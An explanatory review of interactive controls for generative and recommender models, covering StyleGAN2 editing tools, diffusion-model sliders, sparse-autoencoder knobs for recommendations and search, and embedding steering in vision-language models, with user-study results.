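When none of the available sliders makes the change a person wants, GANzilla lets them search for their own editing direction in StyleGAN2. It tries many random directions, groups those with similar results, and shows an edited face for each group. The user picks promising groups, and the software mixes their directions to produce new ones. The user can then try a direction on other faces and adjust its strength with a slider.

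Twelve people, mostly engineers, each used GANzilla to copy three edits. Evirgen and Chen compared each result with 1,000 random edits, and 33 of the 36 results ranked among the five closest to the target. The faces still differed considerably from the targets. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, average similarity rose from 0.39 to 0.45 in the first task, from 0.25 to 0.42 in the second and from 0.38 to 0.54 in the third. Each edit took about seven minutes. The study did not compare GANzilla with another tool.

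Participants also found that a direction could change more than one property at once. One tried to make a face happier and saw the skin tone change as well. To get around this, some did another round of grouping and picked the faces with fewer unwanted changes.

*LatentGandr* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which also uses StyleGAN2, lets the user pick a region of similar pictures from an overview, then adjust the picture with controls calculated for that region alone. This should help because a control that works for lions may not work for foxes. Fifteen students recreated six animal pictures with this tool and six with ordinary GANSlider controls. The results were about equally accurate, but LatentGandr took more actions and time. Several students liked the overview for choosing a starting point and the sliders for fine adjustments, so combining the two might work better than either alone.

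Software can also offer a few new controls in each round and learn from the person's choices. In Chong, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Optimization of Generative Image Modeling using Sequential Subspace Search*, users see four pictures with a slider for each and blend them into one:

z = Σ a_i z_i, where a_i = s_i / Σ s_j.

Here z_i is the vector of picture i and s_i is its slider position. Slider settings of 1, 1, 2 and 0 give the pictures weights of 25%, 25%, 50% and 0%. The software treats the blend as the user's favourite, estimates what else they might like, and offers three new pictures to blend with it.

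With three participants, a round took an average of 17.2 seconds with one slider and 53.4 seconds with four. Four sliders cover far more combinations, so the longer round may still be worth the time. In a separate test, eight people tried to recreate photographs of faces with this tool and with an older one based on drawing. The new tool was faster, and between 62% and 85% of online judges preferred its result, depending on the photograph. This difference can't be attributed to the sliders alone, because the new tool also had painting tools and started from a finished face, while the older one started from a blank canvas.

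*Human-in-the-loop differential subspace search in high-dimensional latent space* (2020) describes a tool that gives users one slider at a time. The tool calculates which directions in the latent space would visibly change the current picture and assigns one of them to the slider. After the user moves the slider, the tool recalculates the directions from the new position. In a user study, people explored more efficiently with this method than with the alternatives tested.

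### Sliders for newer image generators

Many newer generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture that fits a text prompt. Their internal directions are usually harder to interpret than StyleGAN2's, so developers make sliders in other ways. They can subtract the embedding of "a frowning person" from that of "a smiling person" and add the difference to the prompt's embedding. *Concept Sliders* (2023) instead trains a small add-on to the model's weights for each property, and the slider sets how strongly the add-on acts.

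*FreeSliders* (2025) proposes three criteria for a good slider. *Range* is how much it can change the property, *smoothness* is whether the steps in between look right, and *preservation* is whether everything else stays the same. An age slider that goes from 20 to 100 but skips middle age has good range but poor smoothness. A slider that also gives the person a hat fails on preservation.

Automated tests suggest that newer sliders do better on these criteria. *Measured Sliders* (2026) trains each slider on a measurement of the picture, such as its brightness, instead of on a word. Across 553 prompts, the measured property moved steadily in the right direction in 98.9% of tests. The sliders were also 3.3 times as selective as the best competing method.

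But a steady, selective slider may still be hard to use. For *CompSlider*, people compared results for two sliders, and 55% preferred the new method to the older one, while 34% preferred the older one. In the user study for *Text Slider* (2025), people also compared finished pictures. These comparisons are useful evidence about picture quality, but they can't show whether someone would pick the right slider, move it the right distance or notice a side effect.

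In *Varif.ai to Vary and Verify User-Driven Diversity in Scalable Image Generation* (2025), 20 people, most with little or no experience with text-to-image models, used a tool with controls to make sets of generated pictures more varied. They all preferred it to prompting alone when the goal was open-ended, but they went through about as many rounds with it (3.7 on average) as with prompts (3.5). The tool controls the variety of a whole set of pictures, so the results may not apply to a slider that changes one picture.

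A fairer test of sliders would have people pursue the same goals with the same generator, once using sliders and once using prompts. *DimSteer* (2026) used this design for text, with 16 people and one language model behind both interfaces. In a test with pictures, people using prompts should also be able to ask for "slightly older" or "much older". Editors that follow written instructions typically apply an edit at a fixed strength (Adobe Research, 2026), so sliders may help most with adjusting that strength.

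### Controls for recommendations and search

A recommender can give each user an embedding u and each item an embedding v, then rank the items by u·v. Suppose the two numbers in each embedding stand for drama and science fiction. A user at (2, 1) gives these scores to three films:

| Film | Embedding | Science fiction at 1 | Raised to 2 | Raised to 5 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pure drama | (4, 0) | 8 | 8 | 8 |
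| Mixture of both | (2, 3) | 7 | 10 | 19 |
| Pure science fiction | (0, 4) | 4 | 8 | 20 |

Raising the science fiction setting to 2 moves the film that mixes drama and science fiction to the top, a sensible recommendation for someone who likes drama and wants a little more science fiction. Raising it to 5 puts the pure science fiction film first, although this user's past choices lean towards drama. The control works as intended, but the recommendation may be less relevant.

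The numbers in real embeddings are hard to read. *From Knots to Knobs* (Spišák, Peška and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a sparse autoencoder to split a user's embedding into features. The paper proposes labelling these features and showing them to users or editors as "knobs" in a control panel. Someone who wants a change from their usual films could then turn up a knob instead of building a new viewing history.

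*Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models* (2025) applies sparse autoencoders to models that predict a person's next choice from the order of earlier ones. Changing a feature changed the recommendations as its interpretation suggested. *From Insight to Intervention* (2026) uses features to counter popularity bias, the tendency to recommend things that are already popular, and reports a minimal effect on performance.

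Tests of recommender controls need a careful definition of relevance. In a common offline test, researchers hide some of the items a person chose in the past and check whether the recommender ranks them highly. If the person has just used a control to ask for something different, those items are the wrong target, and a control that works well may lower the score. Reducing popularity bias can also lower it, because people are most likely to have chosen popular items.

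A user study could avoid this problem. People would say what they wanted, use the controls, and rate the old and new recommendations without knowing which was which. The study should also include a simple alternative, such as a genre filter, for comparison.

Search engines that compare embeddings could offer similar controls. *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* (2026) cites work on steering semantic search with sparse autoencoder features. Someone searching for "jaguar" might strengthen a feature for animals to rank pages about the car lower. Typing "jaguar animal" might have the same effect, so a control is more useful for a quality that is hard to put into words or that the person wants to adjust by degrees.

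### Changing what a model sees in a picture

A vision-language model turns patches of a picture into embeddings, which a language model then uses to answer questions. Changing those embeddings can change the answers while the picture itself stays the same. de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, find the direction to use by asking the model a question, such as which word best describes an object's colour. They calculate how small changes to the object's embeddings would affect the scores of possible answers, and combine the results into a direction δ from, say, "yellow" to "pink". They then change each patch v that covers the object:

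v′ = v + α‖v̄‖ δ/‖δ‖,

where v̄ is the average of the object's patches. At α = 1, the change is as long as that average embedding, so this is not a subtle adjustment.

The examples in the main text all use one well-known test picture of a man ironing and a yellow taxi. After the researchers steered the taxi towards pink, the model described it as pink. When they removed "blurry", the model described a moving car as having stopped. When they steered a taxi towards "parked" but left the motion blur, the model's description included a made-up reason for the blur.

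The measurements cover far more pictures, from a collection with 261,000 labelled objects. With 16 example pictures for each of four colours, the new method succeeded in steering towards one of those colours 83.5% of the time at α = 1. An ordinary probe succeeded 26% of the time with the same number of examples and 57% with 256. For colours that weren't among the examples, the new method's success rate fell to 25%.

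The new method also had smaller side effects than the probe. When the researchers adjusted both methods to succeed 40% of the time across a wide range of properties, the new method changed the name the model gave the object in 4.7% of cases, compared with 16.8% for the probe. The method is a promising basis for named controls because it has smaller side effects and lets a person start with a question in plain words. But the tests measured only the model's answers, so they don't show whether people could use such controls.

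### Choosing and naming the controls

Developers can make far more sliders than people can use. *Concept Sliders* combined more than 50 without making the pictures worse, but participants in the *GANSlider* study struggled with ten. A tool could still offer 50 if it showed only a few at a time. *GANSlider* suggests letting people search, reorder, hide or merge sliders, or having the tool rank them automatically.

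Labels would help people choose among controls. When participants in the GANSlider study suggested improvements, labels were the most common request, made by 35% of the 78 people who answered. But a label helps only if it accurately describes what the control does. In Ross and colleagues' study, people could type their own labels for the controls on handwritten digits. For the clearest model, different people independently wrote "number", "digit" and "class" for the same control, but for the model with mixed controls, most people wrote nothing. Before naming a slider, a developer could test whether several people agree on what it does. If they don't, a label would probably mislead them.

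Adobe Research notes that users must understand what a generator can change before they can think up useful sliders. *SliderSpace* (Gandikota, Wu and colleagues, 2025) automatically finds a range of directions from a single prompt. This can show people options they would not have thought of, although someone still has to check what each direction does.

GANzilla's users checked what an editing direction did by trying it on several faces at once, and they rated this feature 6.7 out of 7, the highest of any part of the tool. Many also ran the direction backwards, because seeing a smile turn into a frown helped them confirm what the direction did.
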